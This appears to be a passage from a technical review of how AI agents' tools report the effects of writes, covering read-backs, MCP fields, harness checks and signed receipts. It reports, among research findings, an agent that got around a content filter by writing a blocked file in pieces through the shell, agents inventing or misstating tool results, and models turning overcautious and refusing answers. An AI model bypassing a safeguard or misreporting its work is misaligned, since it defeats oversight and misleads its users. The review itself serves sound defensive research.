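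The researchers tested warnings on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts:

| What the agent received | Qwen-3-8B | MiniMax-M2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no critic) | 57.0% | 64.0% |
| General warning | 49.7% | 36.7% |
| Tailored explanation | 54.0% | 24.7% |

The agent's own model generated the tailored explanation, which referred to the task and the suspect action. This explanation was more informative than the general warning, but MiniMax-M2.1 did even worse with it. Most of the harm came from interventions in the first two steps, when the agent often abandoned a correct answer it was about to give.

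Vasudev and colleagues also compared visible warnings with a silent version of the same intervention. Qwen-3-8B scored 49.7% with the visible warning and 52.0% with the silent version, while GLM-4.7 scored 71.0% and 68.7%. They conclude that the warning distracted Qwen-3-8B and gave GLM-4.7 a useful signal. This is plausible, but each difference is only 2.3 points on 100 questions. Their main results also give 66.7% for what appears to be GLM-4.7 with the visible warning, which would turn its gain into a loss. The collapse of MiniMax-M2.1 is much harder to attribute to chance.

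They explain these results with a simple calculation. Let p be the agent's failure rate without intervention, r the share of failing runs that the intervention rescues, and d the share of successful runs that it spoils. Then

change in success rate = p·r − (1 − p)·d,

which is positive only if p > d / (r + d). In a pilot with Qwen-3-8B on ALFWorld, r was about 12% and d about 56%, so warnings could help only if the agent failed more than 82% of the time. It failed 89% of the time in the pilot, and in the full test general warnings raised its success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%.

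The same calculation applies to any extra text in a reply, but an accurate report of what an action did should spoil fewer successful runs than a prediction that may be wrong. Receipt kept this risk low by rarely interrupting without cause. Its terminal detector flagged none of 119 commands that weren't waiting for input, and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B completed all 45 of its question-free runs with Receipt on.

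## What should a tool say about the changes it made?

After a write, a tool should read the state again and report which object the call changed, the old and new values, and whether the call had any effects the agent didn't request. Current protocols let tools return this information but leave it to each tool's developer to include it.

### What a useful reply contains

| Part of the reply | Example | Why the agent needs it |
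|---|---|---|
| The object the tool acted on | customer 417, Ana Ruiz | The name or path in the request may have matched a different object. |
| Values before and after | plan: basic → pro | The new value shows whether the state is right. The old one shows what the call changed and what to restore. |
| Number of objects changed | 3 invoices | An agent that expected to change one invoice will notice the other two. |
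| Whether the call was a no-op | unchanged, text not found | The agent may need to try something else. |
| Anything ignored or overwritten | ignored field "adress" | The agent has no reason to look for this itself. |
| Anything unfinished | email queued, not sent | The agent might otherwise report it as done or start a step that depends on it. |
| A way to check or undo the change | undo ID mv_41 | The agent can correct a mistake without guessing how. |

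A tool doesn't need to report all seven parts for every write. In the calendar experiment, where a renamed field left an event without participants, the message "created event 88 with 0 participants" would have exposed the mistake. But if a tool mentions overwritten files only when there are some, its description should explain this. Otherwise the agent can't tell whether the tool overwrote nothing or never checked.

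A tool that changes nothing should also report why. If an update changed nothing because the record already had the new value, the agent can usually move on, but if no record matched, the agent probably made a mistake. *LIVE-SWE-AGENT* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that writes its own tools as it works. One of them, an edit tool, printed a warning when the text to replace wasn't in the lines the agent had given, whereas `sed` reports success in that case. With Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the ability to write tools raised the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, from 70.6% to 75.4%. The agent also wrote search and analysis tools, so the gain can't be attributed to the warning alone.

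*Callability Is Not Operability* (Wang, 2026) lists similar contents for a structured result: a status, references to the objects, a summary of effects, and information for continuing or verifying the work. Wang tested several changes to tool interfaces on three language models, but did not test structured results separately and describes the evidence for them as weaker. The case for each part listed in the table therefore rests mostly on what an agent can't work out for itself, and only partly on experiments.

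### Why repeating the request proves nothing

Many tools return a sentence that looks like a report but only repeats the request. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, has an official example server for working with files. Glama's *move_file*, a page from a directory of MCP servers, shows the code of its tool for moving a file. The tool composes its reply like this:

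`Successfully moved ${args.source} to ${args.destination}`

Once the rename returns without an error, the tool fills in the two placeholders with the paths from the agent's request, without checking the disk again. The message therefore gives the agent no more information than "success" would. In the earlier notation, the response r depends only on the action a, so r is the same for every final state S' that can follow an error-free rename.

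An echo is more likely to mislead than "success" because its specific paths make it look like an observation. Its one small benefit is that the agent could notice if the harness altered or cut off the arguments.

The same tool's echo can hide the loss of a file. Its description says the move will fail if the destination exists, but the code on the page contains no explicit check. It validates both paths and calls `fs.rename`, a function in the Node.js programming environment. npm's *move-file*, the documentation for an alternative function, describes `fs.rename` as a wrapper for the C function `rename`, which replaces an existing file on Unix-like systems without reporting an error. Unless the path validation catches this case, the tool can overwrite a file and return its usual sentence. An agent that had read the description would then have good reason to believe it had overwritten nothing.

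An echo is harder to recognize when a tool loads a customer record, changes the copy in its memory, saves it and returns that copy. The reply contains a complete record, but its values are the ones the tool tried to save. If the database shortened the address or a rule restored the customer's old plan, the reply will be wrong. The tool should fetch the values after the write, or have the database return what it stored.

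Even values that a tool reads back after a change can be misleading. Some services read from a copy of the database that lags slightly behind, so a read right after a write may return the old value. Another user may also change the record a moment later. Including a version number or timestamp with the values lets the agent judge how far to trust them.

### Redesigning a move_file tool

Suppose a simple `move_file` tool returns "success" whenever the rename raises no error, and that it allows overwriting. An agent makes this call:

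`move_file(source="draft.txt", destination="/work/archive/draft.txt")`

The call can have at least three outcomes:

- Normal move: the tool's current folder is `/work`, and `archive` contains no file called `draft.txt`.
- Overwrite: the current folder is `/work`, but `archive` already contains an older `draft.txt`.
- No-op: the current folder is `/work/archive`, so both paths lead to the same file. On Unix-like systems, `rename` then does nothing and reports success.

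Here are the old reply and a structured one for each:

```
NORMAL MOVE
Old   success
New   {"outcome": "moved",
       "before": {"/work/draft.txt": "7c1e",
                  "/work/archive/draft.txt": null},
       "after":  {"/work/draft.txt": null,
                  "/work/archive/draft.txt": "7c1e"},
       "files_moved": 1,
       "files_overwritten": 0,
       "undo_id": "mv_41"}

OVERWRITE
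Old   success
New   {"outcome": "moved",
       "before": {"/work/draft.txt": "7c1e",
                  "/work/archive/draft.txt": "a05b"},
       "after":  {"/work/draft.txt": null,
                  "/work/archive/draft.txt": "7c1e"},
       "files_moved": 1,
       "files_overwritten": 1,
       "undo_id": "mv_42"}

NO-OP
Old   success
New   {"outcome": "unchanged",
       "reason": "source and destination are the same file",
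       "before": {"/work/archive/draft.txt": "7c1e"},
       "after":  {"/work/archive/draft.txt": "7c1e"},
       "files_moved": 0,
       "files_overwritten": 0}
```

The codes are shortened checksums, which the tool computes from each file's contents, and `null` means that no file is there. (A real tool would use longer codes, so that two different files are very unlikely to share one.)

The "after" values are the same for the normal move and the overwrite, so the tool has to record the old state before it acts. In the no-op, the full paths also show the agent that it was wrong about the current folder, a mistake that probably led it to make the call.

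The redesigned tool works as follows:

1. It converts both paths to full paths. It returns an error if the source is missing or the destination is a folder.
2. It records what is at each path. If both lead to the same file, it returns "unchanged".
3. If the destination holds another file, it saves a backup under a new undo ID.
4. It renames the source file.
5. It looks at both paths again and fills in "after" from what it finds.
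6. If the source is still there or the destination has the wrong checksum, it returns an error with both sets of values.

Step 6 matters most for a move between two disks, where the computer has to copy the file and then delete the original. If the deletion fails, "after" will show the same checksum at both paths, and the agent will know there are two copies.

Another program could still put a file at the destination between steps 2 and 4, and the rename would replace that file without a backup. Linux has a version of `rename` that fails if the destination exists, and the tool can use it whenever it found no file there in step 2.

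Reporting an overwrite doesn't prevent it. A safer tool would refuse to overwrite a file unless the call includes `overwrite: true`. The agent would still need the report when it allows overwriting, because it may not know which file it is about to replace.

### What current protocols provide

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the specification released on July 28, lists several fields that can carry or support such a report:

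| Field | Use |
|---|---|
| `content` | Text, images and other material |
| `structuredContent` | Any JSON value, such as the structured replies above |
| `outputSchema` | A format for the structured content, which the server must follow and the client should check |
| `isError` | A flag for calls that failed |
| Resource link | The address of an object, which the client can fetch |
| `annotations` | Hints about how the tool behaves in general |

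None of these fields is specifically for reporting effects. A developer can write an output schema that requires "before" and "after" values, and a client can then reject a reply that lacks them, though it can't check whether the values are true. The example file server's output schema for `move_file` requires only a string called `content`, which the tool fills with its echo of the request.

Most tools don't have an output schema. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) found that 234 of 1,856 MCP tools, or about 13%, had one.

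The specification distinguishes request errors, such as a call to an unknown tool, from execution errors, such as a date in the past. Clients should pass execution errors to the model but may withhold request errors. A tool that fails partway through a write should therefore return a normal result with `isError` set to true. The flag has only two values, so if three of five records changed, the result's text has to list which ones.

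Structured content may also fail to reach the model. HexDocs' *MCP Server Data Structures Documentation*, which covers a third-party library for building MCP servers, describes structured content as data for the user interface, "excluded from model context". The MCP specification recommends that tools also return the same data as text, and developers should do this for anything the agent needs to know about a write.

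The undo ID in the redesigned tool is known in Model Context Protocol as a handle, an ordinary string that a tool returns and the model passes to a later call. The guidance on handles is that a tool should check the caller's permission each time a handle is used, state in its description how long handles last, and return a clear error when one has expired. An undo tool should also check that nobody has changed the files since the move.

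As described earlier, Anthropic's and OpenAI's own interfaces prescribe even less. A tool can send the same JSON report through either one as text. (The feature called "structured outputs" is unrelated, since it makes the model's own text follow a schema.)

### Declaring effects before the call

MCP's annotations describe a tool before anyone calls it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains the four main ones, which are all true-or-false hints. It defines a read-only tool as one without side effects and a destructive tool as one whose actions are irreversible. Repeating a call to an idempotent tool has no further effect, and an open-world tool interacts with outside services.

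An agent uses a declaration to decide whether to make a call, and a report to learn what the call did. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) gives an example in which a report would come too late. An agent with a budget of €1,500 books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. Both bookings succeed, so the trip is over budget. The agent cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable. The agent needed to know the refund terms before it booked, however detailed the tool's reply was.

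Existing declarations are often missing or too coarse. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) found no annotations on 58.8% of 2,766 tools. Of 194 servers, 72 annotated every tool and the other 122 annotated none. In Trofimov and Novikov's census of 98,291 tools, only 26.0% had no annotations, but a single publisher supplied 45.0% of the tools in the census and annotated all of them. Without that publisher, the share was 47.2%.

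The hint about destructive actions applies only to tools that can change something. Trofimov and Novikov found that 12.9% of all tools were marked so that the hint applied, and 3.1% were marked destructive. No hint covers how to look up an outcome or undo a change.

Declarations can also be wrong. The example file server marks `move_file` as not destructive, although its code appears to let it overwrite files. According to Glama, the same server marks `write_file` as destructive because it overwrites existing files. The MCP specification requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

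In *Contract2Tool*, Babu and Iyer (2026) tried to produce more detailed declarations automatically. Their "contract" for a tool lists what must be available before a call, what the call produces, and how risky it is. They used language models to infer these contracts from different kinds of evidence and compared the results with hand-written contracts using F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1.

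More documentation helped the models infer what a tool requires but not what it does. When they had full documentation instead of only the tool's name, their average score rose from 0.77 to 1.00 for requirements but fell from 0.86 to 0.77 for effects. For example, the documentation for a calendar search might mention a list of events when the next step needs the ID of one particular event.

Records of the state before and after real calls filled this gap. Babu and Iyer used the contracts to build a filter that showed an agent only the tool it needed next. The filter showed the right tool at 84.1% of 283 steps with contracts that Claude Opus 4.8 inferred from documentation, and at every step with contracts from before-and-after records. In a test on 102 tasks, agents succeeded 98.0% of the time with contracts inferred from both documentation and records, 99.0% with hand-written contracts,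 and 77.5% when they saw all 100 tools.

The tools in this test were simulated, and the records came mostly from successful calls, so the results don't show how an agent would handle a call that doesn't have its declared effect. If a harness recorded the declared effect after every "success", its records would contain the same errors as the agent's beliefs.

In *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) wrote the declarations by hand and used them to train small models. Each tool in their simulated office has an effect type (pure calculation, read, write or destructive), a flag for whether it is idempotent, and a "footprint" of the resources it reads and writes. For example, the footprint of `update_event` is the one event whose ID is in the call. Sending an email counts as destructive because the recipients may already have read it.

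A program can use these declarations to check a recorded run without a human or model judge. It looks for destructive calls that the user didn't confirm, repeated writes that weren't safe to repeat, and writes to records that the agent hadn't read. Training on runs built from these declarations raised the Qwen3-4B model's success rate from 53% to 99% on the kinds of tasks it was trained on, and from 74% to 83% in an online shop that wasn't part of its training.

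The models didn't see the declarations by default, and they partly learned to associate asking for confirmation with particular tool names. When Kovalenko and Redchych added the declarations to the tool descriptions, the models got only a little better at asking for confirmation with unfamiliar tools. Having the harness enforce a declaration may therefore be better than relying on the model to read it.

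The harness could also compare the declaration with the report. If `update_event` is declared to write to one event but its reply lists three, the harness can flag the error even if the model doesn't.

### Resilient Write, a redesigned file-writing tool

Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026, *Resilient Write*) built an MCP server for writing files after an agent got stuck saving a report in April 2026. The report contained the beginning of an API key, with the secret part removed, and a content filter blocked the write without returning a structured error. The agent retried the same text five times over about two minutes, then got around the filter by writing the file in pieces through the shell.

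Their main tool, `rw.safe_write`, works in four steps:

1. It checks a condition that the agent chooses. In "create" mode, for example, it stops if the file already exists. The agent can also supply the checksum of the version it expects to replace.
2. It writes the text to a temporary file.
3. It reads that file back and compares its checksum with that of the text it received.
4. It renames the temporary file to the final name, so that a crash can't leave a half-written file.

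The conditions in step 1 make even a short success message more informative. In "create" mode, success means that the tool didn't replace an existing file. With an expected checksum, success means that when the tool checked, the file still had the contents the agent expected. The read-back in step 3 checks the actual state of the temporary file, but not of the file at the final path.

A failed call returns an error type, a likely cause, a suggested action and a retry budget. In the example from the paper, the filter has blocked an API key, the suggested action is to redact it, and the agent has two retries left. Each identical attempt reduces the budget, and at zero the tool does not try again.

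Agyemang and colleagues specify the format of errors in detail but not the reply to a successful write. After such a write, the tool logs the time, path, checksum, size, mode and caller. That log line would be a good reply, with the old file's checksum added to show the agent what an "overwrite" call replaced.

In a replay of the original task with the new tools, the agent first checked for sensitive text, then removed the key and saved the file without the blind retries. Agents are also reported to correct themselves 13 times as often, up from 5% to 65%, and to lose data one-fiftieth as often. These estimates draw on a small language model's ranking of the failures, so they are poor evidence.

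Their benchmark is more useful. In one task, the model had to interpret a warning about an API key, remove the key and save the file. Twelve of the 13 models succeeded in all three attempts. This shows that most current models can use such replies, but the benchmark included no comparison with plain error messages.

### The cost of longer replies

However, detailed return values take up space in the model's context. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* advises developers to return only information likely to affect the agent's next step. In its example, a tool that reads a Slack conversation returns 206 tokens in a detailed format and 72 in a concise one. (A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one.) The agent can choose between them with the tool's `response_format` setting.

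The concise format leaves out IDs, which the agent would need to reply in the same conversation. Anthropic generally recommends names over long codes because Claude made fewer mistakes with names. After changing a record, though, the agent often needs both the name and the ID, since two customers may be called Ana Ruiz and only the ID shows which record changed.

The structured replies for `move_file` are probably 70 to 100 tokens long, and "success" is one or two. Here is a rough estimate for 100 writes, assuming one write per request and no other tool calls:

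| Reply | Extra tokens per write | Extra tokens in the context after 100 writes | Extra input tokens over the whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence summary | 30 | 3,000 | 151,500 |
| Structured reply | 100 | 10,000 | 505,000 |
| Structured reply plus a text copy | 200 | 20,000 | 1,010,000 |

The last column is much larger because the harness sends the whole conversation with every request. The first reply goes into 100 later requests, the second into 99, and so on, for a total of 5,050. Many providers charge less for text they have recently processed, so the bill rises less than this column suggests.

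An extra 10,000 tokens is noticeable but not prohibitive. Anthropic limits a single tool response in its coding agent, Claude Code, to 25,000 tokens by default. Wang cites roughly 55,000 tokens for the tool definitions in a typical setup with several servers, before the agent has done anything. A separate read-back after each write would also use more resources than a longer reply, because it needs another request to the model.

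Space is a bigger problem for bulk changes. If an agent updates 5,000 records, a full list of old and new values won't fit. If the harness cuts the list after 50 records without a notice, the agent may conclude that only 50 changed. A better reply starts with the totals, states what it leaves out and offers the rest on request:

```
Updated 4,988 of 5,000 matching customers.
12 already had the new value. 0 failed.
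Showing 3 changes: 417 basic → pro, 418 basic → pro, 421 trial → pro.
For the others, call get_changes("c88", filter=...).
```

The totals should come first because when a harness shortens a long reply, it often keeps the beginning. The examples should cover different kinds of change where possible. Seeing that one customer was on a trial, for instance, might prompt the agent to check whether it should have included trial accounts.

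The filter matters because even detail on request can bring in more text than the agent needs. Anthropic's *Seeing like an agent* (2026) reports that Claude Code, when given a link to its own documentation, loaded large chunks of text to answer questions that needed one sentence. The developers then gave the job to a second agent that searches the documentation separately and returns only the answer.

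Private data is a stronger reason to leave things out of the reply. An agent that changes a customer's phone number may not have had access to the old one, and a reply with both numbers would put the old one into the agent's context and probably into logs. The tool can instead compare the stored number with the requested one and return `phone: changed, matches request`. This is shorter than repeating both numbers and, as long as the tool reads the stored value for the comparison, much more informative than echoing the request.

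Shortening a secret doesn't hide it if the secret is already short. Resilient Write's check for sensitive text returns at most 16 characters of each match, which hides most of a long API key. But the check also looks for US Social Security numbers, which have 11 characters with hyphens and would appear in full. The agent already has this text in its draft, so the main risk is that the number ends up in a log.

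Checking the result usually adds little time compared with the seconds a model may take to choose its next step. Looking up a file's size or a database row takes milliseconds, while a second request to a remote service may take a few tenths of a second. Computing a checksum for a very large file can take much longer, so the tool could compare sizes instead and report that it did. If a service needs minutes to finish, the tool should return immediately, mark the result as unfinished and include a handle for checking it later.

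## If the tool cannot be changed, can the model or the harness check the effect?

Both the model and the harness can check the effect, usually by reading the state again after the write. Getting the agent to act on the check is harder. In the most detailed experiment on this question, agents that received a correct warning about a bad result usually reported the result anyway. Wrong answers nearly disappeared only when the harness withheld the result. That experiment used lookups, so it is only indirect evidence about writes.

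### A read-back for one write

Suppose an agent records an invoice, and the service answers every such call with "ok". The harness then looks up the same invoice:

```
Write        record_invoice(invoice_id=204, amount=1250)
Reply        {"status": "ok"}

Read-back    get_invoice(204)
             {"invoice_id": 204, "amount": null}
```

To judge the read-back automatically, the harness needs a postcondition, a statement that must be true if the write worked. For an invoice, Mansoor and colleagues use

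C(S') = [row exists] ∧ [row.invoice_id = a.invoice_id] ∧ [row.amount = a.amount]

where a is the agent's call, S' is the state after it and ∧ means "and". C is 1 only if all three parts are true. Here the row exists and has the right ID, but it has no amount, so C is 0. A check that only looked for invoice 204 would have passed. Mansoor and colleagues warn against such existence checks because they can't detect a write that only partly succeeded.

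Their verifier can return true, false or unknown. It returns unknown when a read is inconclusive, for example because a service is slow to show new data.

However, their published algorithm would miss the faulty invoice. It accepts a plain success reply without checking it, and runs the verifier only when the reply is ambiguous, such as after a timeout. To catch silent failures, the harness has to run the verifier after success replies too, which requires at least one extra read per write.

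Even a full postcondition can pass when something is wrong. This one compares the row with the agent's call, so if the agent misread the invoice and sent 1,520, the check would pass. It also doesn't cover other rows that the call may have changed. And if the row already had the right values, a pass doesn't show that the call did anything, which matters if the call was also supposed to send a payment.

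Mansoor and colleagues note that the system can't infer the postcondition from the API call alone, so someone also has to write it. For a simple update, a harness could compare each value it sent with the value the service stored. But services often reformat phone numbers or round amounts, and an exact comparison would treat these harmless changes as failures.

### Telling, warning or withholding

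There are three main ways to handle unreliable results from a tool that can't be changed. The prompt can tell the model to verify them, the harness can check them and add a warning, or the harness can withhold any result that fails the check. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi compared all three in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (November 2026). Their own system, SilentGuard, withholds results that fail the check.

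They first sent queries with plausible mistakes to 15 public research APIs. Ten of the APIs ignored a misnamed filter and returned the unfiltered count with a 200 status. The worst case was ChEMBL, a database of drug-like molecules, which returned 2,921,148 matches instead of 4,225. Three APIs ignored a filter whose value contained a typo, and six returned fewer records per page than requested without an error. Eleven of the 15 had at least one silent fault. SilentProbe found similar faults in commercial services.

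Nothing in a reply like "2,921,148" shows that it is wrong, but further queries can. Suppose a catalog has six tumor samples, of which four passed quality control and two did not. The agent asks how many tumor samples passed, and the harness sends two more queries:

| Query | Working API | API that ignores the quality filter |
|---|---|---|
| Tumor and passed | 4 | 6 |
| Tumor and not passed | 2 | 6 |
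| Tumor | 6 | 6 |
| Do the first two add up to the third? | Yes: 4 + 2 = 6 | No: 6 + 6 = 12 |

This is the count identity. If N is the number of matches, A and B are conditions and ¬ means "not", then

N(A ∧ B) + N(A ∧ ¬B) = N(A).

The harness can run the test without having the right answer. SilentGuard repeats the test for each condition, so a query with three conditions needs six extra queries.

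The main experiment used a simulated catalog of 400 records and 36 questions about how many records matched two or three conditions. The catalog returned only a number. Dip and colleagues introduced six kinds of fault, one at a time, and each fault persisted if the agent tried again. These are the averages for seven open models:

| Remedy | Wrong answers, faulty API | Range across models | Correct answers, faulty API | Correct answers, working API |
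|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.0% | 32–87% | 16.4% | 84.9% |
| Prompt tells the model to run the count check itself | 56.2% | 13–80% | 14.2% | 76.6% |
| Harness runs the check and adds a warning | 70.1% | 19–87% | 14.1% | 86.3% |
| Warning, plus permission to answer "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 0–59% | 5.0% | 83.5% |
| SilentGuard withholds the count | 1.7% | 0–4% | 2.4% | 84.9% |

In the remaining runs, the agent gave no count. The permission helped only together with the check. Without the check, a prompt that urged caution and allowed the same answer left 73.3% wrong. The OK or FAILED declaration worked better on failed lookups, but in those cases the reply visibly lacked a usable value.

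The 70.1% somewhat overstates how often users would be misinformed despite a warning. About 40% of the wrong answers given after a warning mentioned the warning, so a careful reader might have distrusted the number in those answers.

SilentGuard's 1.7% is partly a result of its design. It removes a count that fails the check twice and accepts only a count that has passed. If the agent offers any other count, SilentGuard rejects it up to twice and then answers that the count can't be determined. This leaves few ways to give a wrong answer when the check detects the fault. The more useful findings are that SilentGuard didn't reduce accuracy when the API worked and that a warning alone had so little effect.

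Another comparison separates the evidence from the enforcement. Dip and colleagues had a second model, the judge, rate each result as trustworthy or suspect. They varied whether the judge saw the harness's extra queries and whether the harness acted on its verdict. These are the shares of wrong answers:

| What the judge saw | Verdict as advice | Verdict enforced |
|---|---|---|
| The reply only | 71.7% | 70.8% |
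| The reply and the extra queries | 71.2% | 6.1% |

Neither the extra queries nor enforcing the judge's verdict helped much alone. With the extra queries, the judge flagged 82.4% of the runs that had a fault, but when its verdict was only advice, the agents still reported the flagged count in 77.4% of the flagged runs.

Dip and colleagues also tested three stronger models, all from OpenAI:

| Model | No remedy | Model runs the check | Warning | Warning plus permission | SilentGuard |
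|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.4% | 2.5% | 11.3% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 62.3% | 3.9% | 53.9% | 35.9% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 59.0% | 6.9% | 63.2% | 45.1% | 1.4% |

The table again shows wrong answers with a faulty API. The self-checking instruction in the second column reduced them, but when the API worked, it also cut correct answers from 92.1% to 20.4%, apparently because the models had become too cautious to answer. Sol did well with the warning, though its accuracy with a working API also fell, from 98.6% to 77.8%.

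### The limits of withholding

SilentGuard mostly avoids wrong answers by giving no answer. With a faulty API, 95.8% of its runs ended without a count. If a quarter of calls were faulty, Dip and colleagues estimate that SilentGuard would answer 67% of questions, with 3.3% of those answers wrong. An unguarded agent would answer 90%, with 24.6% wrong. The better choice depends on how harmful a wrong answer is.

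Withholding answers can also discard correct ones. One of the six faults made the API ignore the word "not", which broke the harness's extra queries but usually left the agent's own count correct. This fault probably accounts for most of the fall in correct answers from 16.4% to 2.4%.

The count identity also fails to detect some faults. If a filter for "pass" also matches "pass-provisional", the query for "not pass" leaves out the same records, and the two counts still add up to the total. In a test of the harness without a model, SilentGuard reduced wrong answers on six new kinds of fault only from 61.1% to 24.5%.

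Agents can recover when the check identifies what to fix. Dip and colleagues gave the open models documentation for nine real APIs with one filter name slightly wrong. SilentGuard rejected the unknown filter so the agent could rewrite the query, which raised correct answers from 3.5% to 69.5%. A simple check against each API's published list of parameters did just as well, at 70.8%.

For writes, Dip and colleagues propose checking that "a read returns the write", but they didn't test this. The check would be a simple postcondition and would have the problem with reformatted values described above. The harness can keep a wrong count from the user by withholding it, but withholding the word "success" doesn't undo a bad write, so the harness would have to hold back later steps instead. For example, it could hold an email to a customer about an invoice until the read-back shows the right amount.

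### Outcome Monitors

Many tools don't permit an exact check like the count identity. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, August 2026) uses rules learned from normal results. For example, a price should be positive, a status should be one of the known values, and an order's payment should equal the total of its items. When a result breaks a rule, the harness keeps the result and adds a notice that names the broken rule and lists tools the agent could try. The agent can ignore the notice.

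On 80 difficult ToolMaze tasks with implicit faults, the notices raised the completion rate of four models from 10.9% to 28.1%. A fifth model went from 5 completed tasks to 20. Even with the notices, the models failed most tasks.

The improvement seems to have come from the list of tools. On another set of tasks, notices without the list did no better than no notice, and adding the list back raised completion by 11.4 percentage points. More detail about the broken rule had no measurable effect, but the test could have missed a difference of up to about 18 points.

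This result seems to conflict with SilentGuard's, where warnings barely helped. Dip and colleagues even ran Outcome Monitors in their catalog test, where it left 72.2% of answers wrong. The two tests differ in important ways:

| | SilentGuard's catalog test | Outcome Monitors on ToolMaze |
|---|---|---|
| Typical fault | A plausible but wrong count | A missing field or an impossible value |
| How the harness finds it | Extra queries | Rules learned from normal results |
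| What the agent can do next | Usually nothing, because the fault persists | Often retry or use another tool |
| What the harness does | Withholds the count | Adds a notice |
| Main result | Wrong answers fall from 74.0% to 1.7% | Completed tasks rise from 10.9% to 28.1% |

A wrong count rarely violates a learned rule. In the catalog test, the rules flagged 3.5% of the runs with a fault and 6.2% of the runs without one. On ToolMaze, the notice usually included a useful action to take.

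The learned rules are also less reliable on unfamiliar faults. Panthi and Abdelfattah tested the monitor on eight kinds of fault from a published account of failures in a real agent system. It flagged about 46% of the faults overall, catching 83% of those that affected structured values but only 22% of those inside plausible text. Its notices did not raise task completion. They also made no difference in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, where agents completed 25 of 32 tasks with or without them.

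Learned rules sometimes flag correct results, which is a good reason not to enforce them. On tasks without faults, the notices helped five runs succeed and caused five others to fail. SilentGuard likewise withholds results only after an exact check fails and otherwise adds a warning.

Repeating every call is simpler but dangerous for writes. Dip and colleagues found that on ToolMaze's one-time faults, agents completed 60.4% of tasks with this method and 47.6% with SilentGuard. But across ToolMaze, it also caused an average of 2.36 repeated bookings, payments or messages per run.

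### Signed receipts

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, March 2026) addresses the different problem of agents misreporting their tool results. After each call, the harness creates a receipt with the tool's name, the time, the number of results, some key facts, and checksums of the input and output. It signs the receipt with a key that the model never sees, so the model can't forge receipts. A program then compares the agent's statements with the receipts.

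Basu tested this on 1,800 artificial scenarios in four languages. The program caught 94.2% of invented tool calls, 87.6% of misstated counts and 91.3% of false claims that a search had found nothing. It wrongly flagged 4% of the correct responses.

A receipt would not have helped with the invoice, because it would prove only that the agent called `record_invoice` and that the service returned "ok". The signature covers the action a and the response r but not the new state S'. Basu acknowledges that a receipt remains valid when the tool returned wrong data.

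Receipts become more useful if the agent also reads the record back. The harness would sign the result of `get_invoice`, and the program could compare the agent's claim, "I recorded the invoice for 1,250", with the stored amount, though this check is only as reliable as the read.

### Forecasting the result of a call

A model can also learn to check its expectations. *ANTE* (Ge, Ruan and colleagues, October 2026) trained coding agents to write three things before each call: a one-sentence summary of the current state, a forecast of the result, and whether to trust that forecast. The forecast covers whether a test will pass, fail or give no verdict, and whether the command will exit without an error. After the call, a program compares the forecast with what happened, and the training rewards accurate forecasts that the agent chose to trust.

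During this training, the 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy in forecasting test results rose from 44% to 69%. The model solved 57.2% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.0% for a matched model trained without forecasts.

This method can reveal a false belief only if the belief leads to a wrong forecast:

| Command | The agent's forecast | What happens | Does the mismatch show? |
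|---|---|---|---|
| Run the tests after an edit | They pass | One fails | Yes |
| `mv draft.txt archive/` | No error | Error, because the folder is missing | Yes |
| `mv draft.txt archive` | No error | No error, but the file is now called `archive` | No |
| `cat archive/draft.txt` | No error | Error, because the file isn't there | Yes |

In the third row, the forecast is correct even though the agent is wrong about its files. The agent might have written "archive is a folder" in its summary, but ANTE does not check the summary. The last row shows that the agent can expose the mistake by forecasting the result of a read that would turn out differently if its belief were false.

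Forecasts therefore complement read-backs well. An agent that commits to an expected value before reading the actual one is less able to explain away a surprise, although Ge and colleagues did not test this use.

### What to leave in the history after an error

After a check finds a bad write, the harness could delete the mistake from the agent's history or replace it with the correct call, but neither would fix the database. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues tested the effects of such edits in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (November 2026).

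They paused agents at 319 points in planning tasks where an agent had saved a wrong value. They edited the history but not the saved value, and let GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue. They then measured how many of the next few values ended up correct:

| History the model received | Correct values |
|---|---|
| Unedited | 50.1% |
| A neutral note added | 50.6% |
| A note describing the error and giving the correct value | 65.8% |
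| The wrong call replaced by a correct one marked as done | 43.7% |

The last two histories contained the same correct value. It helped when it appeared in an honest note but did harm when a false call presented it as a completed action, presumably because the model then treated that item as finished. The note and the false call also differed in position and apparent author, so honesty may not explain the whole gap.

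A second experiment, in AppWorld, varied the reply and the state separately. After a database write, the tool's reply reported success or failure, and the effect was either present or absent. The percentages are completed tasks:

| Reply in the history | Effect absent | Effect present |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 28% | 49% |
| Failure | 45% | 38% |

When the action had no effect, performance was 17 points lower after a false success message than after a true failure message. This is some of the most direct evidence that false success messages harm later work. Part of the difference may come from the amount of detail, because the failure message stated that no data had changed, while the success message was often a simple confirmation.

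False failure messages were harmful too. In tasks where the write had added a database row, Claude Sonnet 5 added the row again in 51% of runs after a false failure message, compared with 4% after a true success message. A harness that cannot confirm whether a write worked should therefore label it "unconfirmed" instead of "failed".

Pakhomov and colleagues introduced these mismatches deliberately. In the unmodified AppWorld runs, all 72 writes that returned a success message had taken effect. In the planning tasks, agents declared 1,074 runs finished, and in 393 of them the state contained a wrong value that a tool reply had confirmed. The agent had chosen the wrong value and the tool had saved it, so comparing the stored value with the agent's call would not have revealed the error.

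### Better models or outside enforcement?

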